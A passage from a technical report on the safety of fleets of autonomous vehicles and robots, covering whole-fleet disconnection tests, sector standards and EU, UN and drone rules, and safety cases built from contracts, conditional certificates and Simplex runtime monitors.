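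### Switching off the whole fleet on purpose

An exercise tests people and procedures but does not show where the robots would stop. The warehouse integrator can find that out with a disconnection test, in which every vehicle loses a shared service at the same moment.

The integrator can do the first part in a simulator, without moving any vehicles. It takes the recorded positions of all 100 vehicles at 300 random moments, applies the fallback rule and checks whether any escape route is blocked. As in the tests with false data, 300 cases without a failure suggest a true failure rate below 1%, provided the simulated vehicles stop where real ones would.

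The integrator then tests the fallback in the building, outside working hours and with only trained staff present, starting with five vehicles, then 20, then all 100. Small groups come first because a fault is easier to control with fewer vehicles, but the integrator needs the full fleet to see how the vehicles block each other.

| What the integrator cuts | What the vehicles should do | What may go wrong |
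|---|---|---|
| Wireless network | Finish the released stretch, then stop | Some stop in a crossing or in front of an exit |
| Camera positions | Slow down, drive a few metres on wheel measurements, then stop | Some continue with the last position they received |
| Fleet manager | Finish the released stretch, then wait | A backup server starts with old orders |
| The circuit that powers all three | The same, without any message from outside | The control room display also goes dark |

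Each cut should last long enough for every timer to expire. The integrator should also test a connection that returns for five seconds and drops again, because a vehicle that restarts its timer each time may never reach its fallback. It is also useful to test data that freeze but keep arriving, since the vehicle may not detect the loss.

During each run, staff record the time until the last vehicle stops, the smallest distance between vehicles, every blocked aisle or exit, and how long each exit stays blocked. Averaging across exits would be misleading, because people behind a blocked exit are not helped by 19 clear ones elsewhere. If a vehicle stops on an escape route even once, the integrator should change the fallback and repeat the test.

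Recovery time should be measured separately, from the moment the service returns until 90% of the vehicles work normally again. Restarting all the vehicles at once could cause another failure. Someone may have pushed a vehicle aside by hand, so its position estimate is wrong, or an order from before the outage may send a vehicle into an aisle that is now blocked. The manager should check every vehicle's position against the camera data and replace old orders before any vehicle moves.

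The order in which vehicles restart also matters. If three vehicles stand in a row in a narrow aisle, the last one may have to reverse out before the others can move. Smith saw the same problem in San Francisco, where some robotaxis blocked others, and he doubts that a system that treats each car separately can resolve it. The manager should first release the vehicles that block exits, then those that block other vehicles, and then the rest in groups. Releasing five vehicles every two minutes gets the whole fleet moving again in about 40 minutes and lets staff halt the process if one group behaves unexpectedly.

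Because disconnecting several hundred robotaxis in traffic would be unsafe, an operator can run the simulation with recorded positions and then disconnect a few cars on a closed track. A draft Beijing specification for such tracks, *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分* (北京市市场监督管理局), includes tests of minimal-risk strategies, driverless operation and communication between car and cloud. A track cannot reproduce a full ring road, so the operator still needs the simulation to estimate how many cars would try to stop on the same shoulder. It could then disconnect a few cars on quiet streets at night, each with a driver but no passengers, and compare where they stop with the simulated stopping places.

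## Applying the safety standards of each sector

An operator usually needs someone outside the company to accept the results of its disconnection tests, such as a customer, an insurer, a labour inspector or a licensing authority. These outsiders judge a fleet by the rules of its sector. Most of these rules were written for single machines, so a manufacturer can follow them without considering what happens when 100 machines stop together.

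A regulation binds everyone it covers, but a standard is an agreement among engineers and companies that binds only those whose contract or national law refers to it. In the European Union, if the European Commission has listed a standard for a particular law, authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Standards bodies revise their documents every few years, so an assessor should confirm the edition before relying on any standard.

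### Warehouses and factories

ISO 3691-4 is the main international standard for driverless forklifts, tugs and carts. Its second edition, *Industrial trucks* (2023), covers automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. The manufacturer has to verify the brakes, speed control, stability and detection of people, among other things. One annex lists how to verify each requirement, and another specifies how to prepare the area where the trucks drive.

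The standard also defines a driverless truck system as one or more trucks plus the components that manage them, including external traffic control and communication. A fleet manager is therefore part of the system, even if another company supplies it.

In the United States, the R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots. Part 1, from 2020, is for manufacturers, and Part 2, from 2023, is for integrators, who must assess the risks of the complete installation. The series is voluntary, but customers can require it by contract. A German guideline, VDI's *Automated guided vehicle systems (AGVS)* (2022), divides the work further, with separate chapters on the duties of those who make the whole system, the vehicles, and the infrastructure around them.

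### Keeping safety on the vehicle

Manufacturers usually keep the safety functions on the vehicle. A safety scanner and a certified controller stop it when a person is in its way, while the fleet manager only decides where it goes. The manufacturer can certify the vehicle once, and the operator can then update or replace the fleet manager without repeating the certification tests. This division is sensible because a server whose software changes every few weeks would be hard to certify as a safety device.

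ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, grades the reliability of a safety function in five performance levels, from a to e. Detecting people usually requires level d, which allows less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours on average. If each of 100 vehicles has a scanner that fails dangerously once in two million hours on average, the fleet will have one such failure about every 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years of continuous work, and each failure will affect one vehicle. The performance level does not reflect how many vehicles a failure affects, so a central camera computer that supervises every corner could reach the same level with the same failure rate, even though its failure would affect all 100 vehicles at once.

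A certified vehicle can still be unsafe at a blind corner. According to ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks*, the brakes should be able to stop the truck within the range of its personnel detection. For the forklift in the earlier example, a five-metre scanner range is enough on an open floor, but at a blind corner a rack blocks the scanner's beam, so whoever sets the speed there has to account for the rack.

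The division is also harder to maintain for robots with little onboard sensing, such as those at Volvo. As long as each robot's radar and bumper can stop it in time at its permitted speed, the ceiling cameras have no safety function. If the operator raised the speed beyond that limit, people's safety would depend on the cameras, the network and the computers behind them.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

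The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027 and applies directly in every member state. It covers warehouse vehicles, hospital carts and most other mobile machines, but not road vehicles, farm tractors or aircraft that come under their own laws. Manufacturers must assess the risks and show that each product meets essential health and safety requirements. Machines sold under the old directive before that date can stay on the market.

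Several machines count as one if they serve the same purpose and someone has arranged and controlled them "so that they function as an integral whole". The manufacturer of the combined machine must assess the risks that arise when the machines interact. A fleet of 100 forklifts under one fleet manager may or may not meet this definition. The forklifts share aisles and depend on the fleet manager to keep them apart, which suggests they are one machine, but each can carry a pallet without the others. If they are one machine, someone has to take legal responsibility for the whole fleet, so the integrator's role can no longer go unfilled.

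The regulation also requires that losing or regaining a network connection not create a hazard, and that a machine not start unexpectedly when the connection returns. Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks by third parties as well as accidental faults. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and the control system must keep a record of each safety software version for five years after its upload. The disconnection test and the tests with false data can supply part of the evidence that a fleet meets these requirements.

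An autonomous mobile machine that has a remote supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. This is a reasonable precaution for one machine, but if a single server provides the function for 100 vehicles, they must all stop if it fails. The requirement does not specify whether a vehicle may first move out of an escape route, so the integrator should settle this with the manufacturer. A second server may also be worth its cost.

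The supervisor may only start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and only when able to see its movement and working area. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions "by itself", even when a supervisor gives the orders. Autonomous machines must also either work inside a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, and some need both. A robot without such a device must therefore stay inside an enclosure, even if the site has ceiling cameras, unless the cameras and robot legally count as a single machine. An integrator relying on this interpretation should get it confirmed before buying the cameras.

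### AI in safety components

A camera that uses a neural network to recognize people may also be subject to the EU's AI Act of 2024, which classifies many AI safety components as high-risk. This classification brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping. The Act's first annex lists the relevant product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, but for those covered by Section B, the EU has to write the requirements into the rules for each kind of product.

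An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved machinery from Section A to Section B. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment under the AI Act for a safety component and another for the complete machine. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, requires them to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply with the machinery rules.

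The change is controversial. Social Europe's opinion piece *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls it "so concerning" because AI increasingly replaces mechanical safeguards, and its failure can kill. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, notes that the change aims to reorganize the duties, but that their effect will depend on how the Commission words them. The move need not cause a delay, because high-risk AI in the products that remain in Section A also has until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Workers would lose protection if the Commission missed its deadline or wrote weaker requirements.

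The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems that only improve performance or efficiency do not count. A supplier could therefore sell a ceiling camera as a tool for smoother traffic and stay outside the definition. If an integrator then lets forklifts drive faster when that camera reports an empty corner, the installation relies on the camera for safety, a purpose the supplier never declared. The integrator should ask the supplier to state the camera's intended purpose in writing.

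The Machinery Regulation already has stricter assessment procedures for some products, including devices that detect people. Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" need an even stricter procedure, which must involve an independent testing body. The wording does not make clear whether this category includes a neural network that stops learning before delivery, as most camera software does. A supplier should ask the testing body early, because the answer affects cost and schedule.

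Road vehicles were in Section B from the start, so their duties depend on what the EU writes into vehicle law. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk duties reach vehicle safety components. That is doubtful, since Cuatrecasas ties the date to Section A. ERTICO also lists traffic management infrastructure among the stand-alone systems to which the AI Act applies from 2 December 2027. A roadside camera could therefore come under the AI Act while the car that uses its detections comes under vehicle law.

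### Example: ceiling cameras for faster corners

Suppose the warehouse has 20 blind corners and limits its vehicles to 1.4 metres per second there, so that the safety scanner alone can stop them in time. The operator wants to install a camera above each corner and allow 2 metres per second whenever the camera reports that nobody is near.

The integrator should treat the camera's report of a clear corner as permission to drive faster. A vehicle drives at 2 metres per second only while it keeps receiving recent messages that the corner is clear, and otherwise slows to 1.4 metres per second. A broken camera or a lost connection then delays the vehicle but does not endanger anyone. But if the camera wrongly reports that the corner is clear, the vehicle arrives too fast for its scanner to prevent a collision, so the camera has taken over part of a safety function.

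The distance the camera must cover depends on the delay. Suppose a vehicle takes up to 0.5 seconds to receive a warning that a person has come into view, or to detect that its permission has expired. It then needs 0.3 seconds to react and two seconds to brake to a stop. In these 2.8 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume, covers about 4.5 metres. The camera must therefore cover at least 4.5 metres of the hidden aisle, measured from the vehicle's path. If the network adds another second of delay, the distance grows to about 6.1 metres. An upgrade to the wireless network can therefore affect safety even if the vehicles and cameras are unchanged.

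Under the European Union's machinery rules, a change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The risk must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. Here, the higher speed increases the risk at the corner, and the cameras are new protective devices that require a new input to the vehicles' safety controllers. The change therefore appears to be a substantial modification if the vehicle makers did not plan for such cameras.

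Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for what they changed. This is the integrator if it does the work under its own responsibility, or the operator if its own technicians do the work. If only one of the two vehicle makers already offers the camera input as a tested option, the simplest solution is to let that maker's 60 vehicles drive faster and keep the other maker's 40 at 1.4 metres per second.

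| Assessment to reopen | Who reopens it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controller of the vehicle | Each vehicle maker, or whoever modifies the vehicle without the maker | It slows down when the permission is missing or too old |
| Camera and its software | Camera supplier, with an independent testing body if required | It detects people reliably, including those who crouch or are partly hidden |
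| Wireless link | Integrator | Only the right camera can give permission, and no old message counts as new |
| Complete installation | Integrator | One fault cannot give false permission at all 20 corners |
| Driving area | Integrator and operator | Each camera covers the required distance even when the racks are full |
| Workplace and training | Operator, as the employer | Staff report moved or blocked cameras, and know who may restore the higher speed |

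The fourth row needs particular attention if all 20 cameras send their images to one computer. Each corner might pass its own test, yet a software error could make that computer report every corner as clear. The integrator can have a separate device check that the images are still changing, and can place a test object in each camera's view at regular intervals. These checks detect a frozen image or a failed detector, but not software that fails to recognize people in an unfamiliar posture.

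The integrator could also take a shortcut and let the fleet manager raise the speed limit in its zone settings, instead of connecting the cameras to the vehicles' safety controllers. No hardware on the vehicle changes, so the people involved may not realize that they have modified a safety function, but the regulation also covers changes made by digital means.

The operator should therefore check whether the gain is worth the work. The higher speed saves about two seconds over a ten-metre approach. A vehicle that passes 30 blind corners an hour would save one minute an hour, so a fleet of 100 would gain as much time as roughly two extra vehicles would provide. Buying two more vehicles could be cheaper, and the corners would remain as safe as before.

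### Delivery carts in hospitals

A hospital delivery cart is usually a machine, not a medical device. In the EU and the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Transporting linen, meals or medicines is not a medical purpose. If the same robot also measured a patient's temperature or chose a dose, the medical-device rules could apply.

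ISO 3691-4 suits hospitals less well than warehouses because it excludes the additional hazards of public zones, which are open to people without training or instruction, and of places with specific hygienic requirements. A hospital corridor can be both. The standard refers to ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, for public zones. The VDI guideline includes vehicles that perform service tasks in publicly accessible areas, but it is not law.

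There may be good evidence that a hospital's robot cart is safe in a basement tunnel used only by trained staff, but much weaker evidence that it is safe on the ward upstairs, where it meets visitors and patients with walking frames. The hospital should ask the maker which areas its assessment covers, and find out who assessed the connection between carts, lifts and fire doors. The cart's maker may consider the lift another company's product, and the lift company may not have planned for ten carts waiting outside the lift during an evacuation.

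### Mines

ISO 17757 (second edition, 2019) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines in mining and earthmoving. It calls for a risk assessment that covers the machine together with its positioning, communication and supervision. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

Western Australia, where many driverless haul trucks work, published a code of practice for mobile autonomous mining in 2015. The code focuses on the mine operator, who has to control access to the autonomous area, manage changes to the system and prepare for emergencies. A code of practice is weaker than a regulation, but an inspector or court can use it to judge what an operator could reasonably have done. The state's mine safety law changed in 2022, so an operator should check the code's current legal status.

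These documents come closer to a fleet assessment than most, partly because one operator runs the whole mine and can decide who enters. The central system often has to track vehicles with human drivers, which it can only do if their position equipment works. If a pickup enters with a faulty transmitter, the haul trucks have to rely on their own sensors to detect it. An assessor should therefore ask what stops such a vehicle at the gate, as well as how the trucks react if it gets in.

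### Cars and roadside equipment

The rules for road vehicles are more fragmented. The table gives the main ones, apart from China's mandatory standard described earlier.

| Rule | What it covers | Evidence | Binding | Data from other machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Malfunctions of a car's electronics | Hazard analysis, safety requirements, tests | Through contracts and industry practice | The developer has to state what it assumes about outside sources |
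| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken | Search for situations that mislead the car, then tests | Through contracts and industry practice | A wrong report can be such a situation |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Vehicles that drive without human supervision | Safety case | Voluntary | The argument has to cover any outside data that safety depends on |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Cybersecurity | Audited management system, risk assessment, tests | Yes, in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it | Its list of threats includes false messages and attacks on the manufacturer's servers |
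| ETSI TS 103 324 and SAE J3224 | Messages that carry shared detections | Conformity with the message format | Voluntary | They specify what to send, but not how far a car should trust it |
| ETSI TS 103 759 | Reports about suspicious senders | Conformity with the report format | Voluntary | A car can report a sender to a central authority |

One wrong position can involve several of these documents. Suppose a car receives a roadside camera's report that places a cyclist half a metre from their true position. If a fault in the car's receiver caused the error, ISO 26262 applies. If the receiver works but the car's software relies too heavily on an inaccurate report, ISO 21448 applies. If someone altered the report, it is a cybersecurity matter. The error affects the car's braking in the same way in each case, but a manufacturer with a separate team for each cause may run three sets of tests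 while each team assumes that another has dealt with a misaligned camera outside the car.

Misbehaviour reports do not protect a car immediately either, because the authority needs time to collect reports and decide whether to revoke a certificate, while the car has to brake within a second or two. The reports help to remove a sender that keeps transmitting false messages, much like the trust scores described earlier.

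### What the UN adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as a common set of safety requirements and a shared method for checking vehicles. The decision did not immediately allow any car onto the road.

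There are two texts because countries belong to two different agreements. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve each vehicle type before sale and recognize each other's approvals. It has the provisional number 185, and the June vote did not bring it into force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States and China must turn into national rules before it binds manufacturers.

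Both rely less on fixed tests than traditional vehicle rules do. According to Japan's representative, they put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring of cars in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence for the global text includes simulations, track tests and drives in real traffic. The manufacturer must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.

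The evidence is mainly about one vehicle, although monitoring in service can reveal a fault that many cars share. For example, an authority that receives reports from the whole fleet could notice that several cars have misjudged the same kind of towed vehicle, but only after the first cars had made the mistake.

Remote assistance, which was overloaded in San Francisco, is less well covered. The draft regulation referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only "remote termination", according to a proposal for a second version summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The proposal is to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. Without these definitions, one manufacturer could use a term for staff who give advice while another used it for staff who move the car, which would make it harder for an authority to compare their staffing.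 The experts amended the fallback requirements before the June vote, so an assessor should not work from the draft circulated in April.

### Drones

In Europe, drone flights too risky for the basic rules, but not risky enough to need the full certification required of airliners, usually require an operational authorization. The operator often prepares for it with a specific operations risk assessment (SORA), a method developed by a group of national aviation authorities. It estimates the risk to people on the ground, based mainly on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the risk of meeting other aircraft. The higher the combined risk, the stronger the evidence the operator has to provide about the drone, the crew and the procedures.

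This calculation starts with one drone, but at Docklands the wind brought down most of a swarm. An operator therefore also has to assess the loss of the whole swarm, including what happens if every drone carries out the same emergency command. In the United States, the small-drone rules require a waiver before one pilot can fly several drones at once, so the authority can ask for this evidence before granting it.

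Europe's U-space rules for managing drone traffic have applied since January 2023. In designated airspace, operators have to identify their drones over a network, obtain permission for each flight and use shared traffic information. These binding rules deal directly with data from other aircraft and help keep different operators' flights apart. They are less useful within a drone show, where all the drones follow one operator's plan. The new EU amendment on AI affects aviation only indirectly. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission has to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules.

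### Coverage of machines, sites and fleets

The last column covers causes that affect many machines at once. "None found" refers to the subject named in that cell, and local rules may still exist.

| Rules | Single machine | Site or operating area | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 3691-4 | Brakes, speed, stability, detection of people | Preparation of the driving area | Traffic control is part of the system |
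| R15.08 | Part 1, for manufacturers | Part 2, for integrators | Only as far as the integrator's risk assessment includes it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Essential safety requirements | Machines that work as an integral whole | Interactions and network loss; none found on how many machines may stop at once |
| EU rules on AI | Safety components | Traffic management infrastructure | Only if a shared system has a declared safety purpose |
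| Hospital carts | Machinery rules | Public corridors lie outside ISO 3691-4 | Depends on the hospital's own assessment of carts, lifts and doors |
| ISO 17757 and Western Australia's code | Autonomous mining machines | Access, changes, emergencies | Central supervision and communication |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | Faults, misjudgements and the safety case | Conditions in which the car may drive | Only as far as the developer includes shared causes |
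| UN Regulation No. 155 | Cybersecurity of the vehicle type | Not its subject | Attacks through the manufacturer's servers |
| UN rules on automated driving | The entire driving task | Conditions in which the system may drive | Monitoring in service; none found on the capacity of remote staff |
| ETSI and SAE message standards | Content of messages | Roadside senders | Reports about suspicious senders, but no limit on joint failures |
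| SORA | Size, speed and equipment of the drone | People below and other air traffic | The operator has to add the loss of a whole swarm |
| U-space | Network identification | Designated airspace | Separation between flights, but not within a dense drone show |

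## Building a safety case when other agents shape the inputs

Where a sector's rules do not cover the whole fleet, the operator has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a robot that works alone, the manufacturer can test everything the argument relies on. A robot in a fleet may also rely on a camera, a network or another vehicle that someone else owns and can change, so the argument needs commitments from those owners.

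### The numbers behind one stop

Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a person standing around a bend, where only a ceiling camera can see them. By the time the robot's brakes take hold, the camera's measurement is 0.2 seconds old. The reported position may be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, and the robot slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. To stop in time, it needs a reported distance of at least

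speed × age + position error + speed² / (2 × braking) = 2 × 0.2 + 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 2.0 metres

If the measurement is one second old, the robot has travelled two metres since the camera took it, and the distance grows to about 3.6 metres.

Someone must guarantee each of these numbers, and each guarantee depends on an assumption about something else. Engineers call each guarantee, together with its assumption, a contract, though it need not be a legal document.

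| Guarantee | Who gives it | Assumption | How the robot checks it while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of at most 2 m/s | Vehicle maker | Wheels of the specified size | Compares two separate wheel sensors |
| Age of at most 0.2 s | Integrator, with figures from the camera and network suppliers | The network is not overloaded | Times the camera's reply on its own clock |
| Position error of at most 0.3 m | Camera supplier | Nobody has moved the camera since calibration | Compares camera and scanner when both detect the same object |
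| Braking of at least 1.5 m/s² | Vehicle maker | Dry floor, permitted load | Measures its deceleration at ordinary stops |
| A report of every person in the area | Camera supplier | Enough light, a clean lens | Cannot check it at the bend |

If the robot calculates a measurement's age from its time stamp, a wrong clock could make an old measurement look new. It is safer for the robot to send the camera a random number, which the camera attaches to the next image it takes. The time between sending the number and receiving it back is always longer than the age of the image. If that time plus the brakes' delay is below 0.2 seconds, the guarantee holds even if the two clocks disagree.

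The last row does not appear in the formula, but even a short braking distance does not help if the camera misses the person. The robot cannot test at the bend whether its camera would detect someone, so the evidence has to come from the supplier's tests and from regular checks with a test object.

A single error limit may also be too simple for a neural network. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses perception contracts, which specify, for each true situation, the set of values that the perception software may report. A proof that the robot is safe for every value in that set does not depend on how the network works inside. Researchers have used data to build such contracts for lane keeping and automatic landing. Each contract applies only to the conditions it was built for, so one based on daylight images would not cover a dark aisle.

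A robot can check a guarantee only if the message contains the necessary information. In *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks*, Zhang and colleagues propose that each shared detection carry its spatial alignment, validity period and calibrated confidence, but only "where available". If one of these is missing, the robot should assume the worst permitted value or ignore the message.

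Permission to drive fast also has to expire. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proves a rule for renewing it in time. If renewal takes up to 0.15 seconds and the robot checks every 0.05 seconds, the robot must start renewing while more than 0.2 seconds remain. Otherwise a backup controller takes over, and it must still be able to keep the robot safe at that moment. The proof assumes an upper limit on renewal time, but renewal over a busy wireless network may exceed any such limit, so the robot needs the backup even if renewals normally arrive on time.

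### Testing at the limits of the guarantees

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) tests what happens when a designer ignores the tolerances in these guarantees. In its simulation, a warehouse robot drives 12 metres to a dock at up to 0.5 metres per second while a worker crosses its path. The robot must stay at least 0.40 metres from the worker. Its perception software guarantees that reports are at most 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance by at most 0.30 metres.

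From such guarantees the researchers calculated what the robot's controller must do. It has to keep a reported distance of at least

0.74 metres + the robot's own movement + 1.5 m/s × time

where the time runs from the measurement to the controller's next decision. The 0.74 consists of the required 0.40, the perception error of 0.30 and two small tolerances of 0.02. The 1.5 metres per second is the assumed limit on how fast the worker's body can approach. With a report 0.40 seconds old and 0.05 seconds until the next decision, a robot at full speed needs about 1.6 metres.

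The researchers compared this requirement with a simpler one that treated every report as exact and current. Of 384 possible designs, 12 met the calculated requirement, and all 12 stayed safe when the other components worked at the limits of their guarantees. The simpler requirement was met by 112 designs, 88 of which were unsafe at those limits.

A language model chose designs from this menu, and the researchers ran one of the 88 unsafe ones in the full simulation. It passed all 30 ordinary runs. The researchers then searched for conditions at the edge of the guarantees, where the design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, in one case to 0.14 metres. The other components kept their guarantees in all six. This is not a failure rate for ordinary work, because the researchers had searched for these conditions. But the failures show why the integrator should also test the robot at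 the bend with every message 0.2 seconds old and every position 0.3 metres off.

A controller can also break an assumption that another component relies on. In the same simulation, the positioning software guaranteed an accurate position at rest only if the robot had turned slowly before stopping. One controller turned the robot too fast, and in all nine runs the robot reported that it had docked when it was still 0.26 metres away.

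### Why certification is hard

The requirements calculated for a robot can change even if nobody modifies it. When Damera and colleagues allowed perception reports to be 0.80 seconds old instead of 0.40, none of the 288 designs they checked still met the calculated requirement. At the bend, a camera update that recognizes people better but takes 0.3 seconds longer would raise the robot's required distance from 2.0 to 2.6 metres. The supplier might release the update as a safety improvement, unaware that it breaks a guarantee in someone else's safety case.

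Test conditions also change with the fleet, because the robots react to one another. A robot that always gives way at a crossing may pass every test alone but wait forever when it meets another robot that does the same. If the operator adds 20 vehicles or updates half the fleet, the other vehicles meet different traffic even though their software hasn't changed.

An error limit also doesn't protect against deliberate attacks. In the attack that shifts real cars by up to half a metre, Zhang and colleagues kept the errors below the thresholds of existing defences. A supplier can measure how often the error of an uncompromised camera exceeds 0.3 metres, but errors caused by an attacker have no stable rate to use in the calculation. For attacks, the safety case has to show what the robot does if a report is as wrong as an attacker can make it.

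Finally, there are too many combinations to test. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) describes farm implements that control the speed and steering of the tractor pulling them. Suppose a farmer can choose from 20 tractors, 50 implements and 10 additional sensors. That makes 10,000 combinations, or 270,000 if each product exists in three software versions. The products on sale at the time worked only in fixed pairs that the manufacturers had analysed in advance.

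*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) points out that a combination of safe systems is not automatically safe, because safety depends on what the combination does and where. The maker of one product cannot judge that alone, so testing each product separately is not enough.

### Certificates that depend on conditions

The German research institute Fraunhofer IESE and its partners have developed certificates that machines evaluate when they meet. A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, lists several guarantees and, for each one, the demands that other machines must meet. Experts check the argument behind it before the product goes on sale, as they would for an ordinary certificate. The machines check only which demands their current partners meet. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) traces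 the idea to the computer scientist John Rushby, who proposed doing the certification itself just in time.

Suppose that at the bend the robot's own scanner can detect a standing person only 0.6 metres ahead, while the camera can report them 2.1 metres ahead. The robot's certificate could then contain three levels.

| What the camera guarantees | Permitted speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
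| Age up to 0.2 s, error up to 0.3 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m |
| Age up to 1 s, error up to 0.3 m | 1.2 m/s | 2.0 m |
| Nothing | 0.9 m/s | 0.5 m, using the scanner with a reaction time of 0.3 s |

If the network slows, the robot drops to the second level and keeps working. Without the certificate, the integrator would have to assume the worst case everywhere and limit the robot to 0.9 metres per second.

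Schneider, Trapp and colleagues describe similar levels for a baler that controls a tractor. One danger is that the tractor starts moving by itself while someone stands next to it. The requirement for preventing this is stricter near houses, where bystanders are more likely. If the tractor meets only the weaker requirement, the baler can offer full automation in remote fields but not near houses. If the tractor doesn't meet even that, the baler may not start it from a standstill. The baler could use satellite positions to tell the areas apart, but then safety also depends on the accuracy of those positions, which could have been wrong by several metres during the solar storm of May 2024.

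The researchers see these certificates as a first step towards digital dependability identities, which *DEIS* (2021) describes as modular, machine-readable safety cases. Each identity accompanies a product throughout its life and contains the requirements, arguments and evidence.

Several projects have shown that the technique can run on real machines. *Live in ConSerts* (Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos, 2021) reports practical experience on equipment from microcontrollers to cloud servers. Schmidt and colleagues also generated the checking software automatically and tried it on a manufacturing task with a robot. SESAME, a European project on groups of robots, developed an executable form of dependability identities. According to PAL Robotics' *SESAME*, the project had 18 partners and about €7 million in funding, and its demonstrations included a team of mobile robots in a hospital. The project's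 own report, CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, claims "significant improvements" for engineers but gives no figures, and none of this work is evidence that the certificates reduce accidents.

The main difficulty is reaching agreement. A camera and a robot can compare a guarantee with a demand only if their makers define both in the same way. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts* therefore adds a sector-wide step to the usual safety process. Schneider, Reich and colleagues consider the certificates relatively lightweight but call the lack of shared formats and protocols a significant obstacle. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, a guide for practitioners, acknowledges that the approach has so far been accessible mainly through scientific papers.

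The most serious objection is that such a certificate records what a partner has promised, not whether the promise is true. A camera still has a valid certificate after a forklift knocks it out of alignment or someone hacks it. To address this, the designers add runtime evidence, making each guarantee also depend on something the machines measure at that moment. For example, the camera could check that a painted mark on the floor still appears in the right place. That would reveal the misalignment, but not a person the software fails to recognize or a camera that falsely reports the mark's position. Conditional certificates are therefore most useful between known partners who make honest mistakes, such as the two vehicle makers and the camera supplier in the warehouse.

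### Runtime monitors with a simple backup

Because nobody can fully verify the main software, another approach adds a monitor that, when it predicts danger, hands control of the robot to a much simpler program that engineers have verified. This design is called the Simplex architecture. According to *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), it has influenced robotics software and, through the standard ASTM F3269, the use of drones. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues used it for several robots on a surveillance task, and the robots stayed safe in simulation even with untrusted components.

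The monitor must act while the backup can still prevent the collision. The robot at the bend needs 1.3 metres to brake, and if its monitor checks ten times a second, it may travel another 0.2 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup at least 1.5 metres before the point of collision, plus an allowance for errors in the data. The backup is simple for a robot that can stop, but more complicated for a drone.

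The approach is weaker when several vehicles' monitors work independently. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 46 routes with two to eight automated cars each. It compared cars without a monitor, cars with individual monitors and cars coordinated by a roadside computer. The table gives the number of collisions and deadlocks for three kinds of driving software.

| Driving software | Collisions: no monitor | Individual monitors | Roadside computer | Deadlocks: no monitor | Individual monitors | Roadside computer |
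|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| UniAD | 142 | 25 | 12 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| VAD | 133 | 26 | 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 |

The individual monitors prevented many collisions but caused more deadlocks, because each car yielded without knowing which one should go first. The roadside computer assigned the order and kept it from one moment to the next, so the cars did not all yield at once.

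Better information alone did not reduce collisions. In one test with TCP, the roadside computer kept its full view of the scene but chose the best evasive path for each car separately. The paths conflicted, causing almost four times as many collisions as with no monitor.

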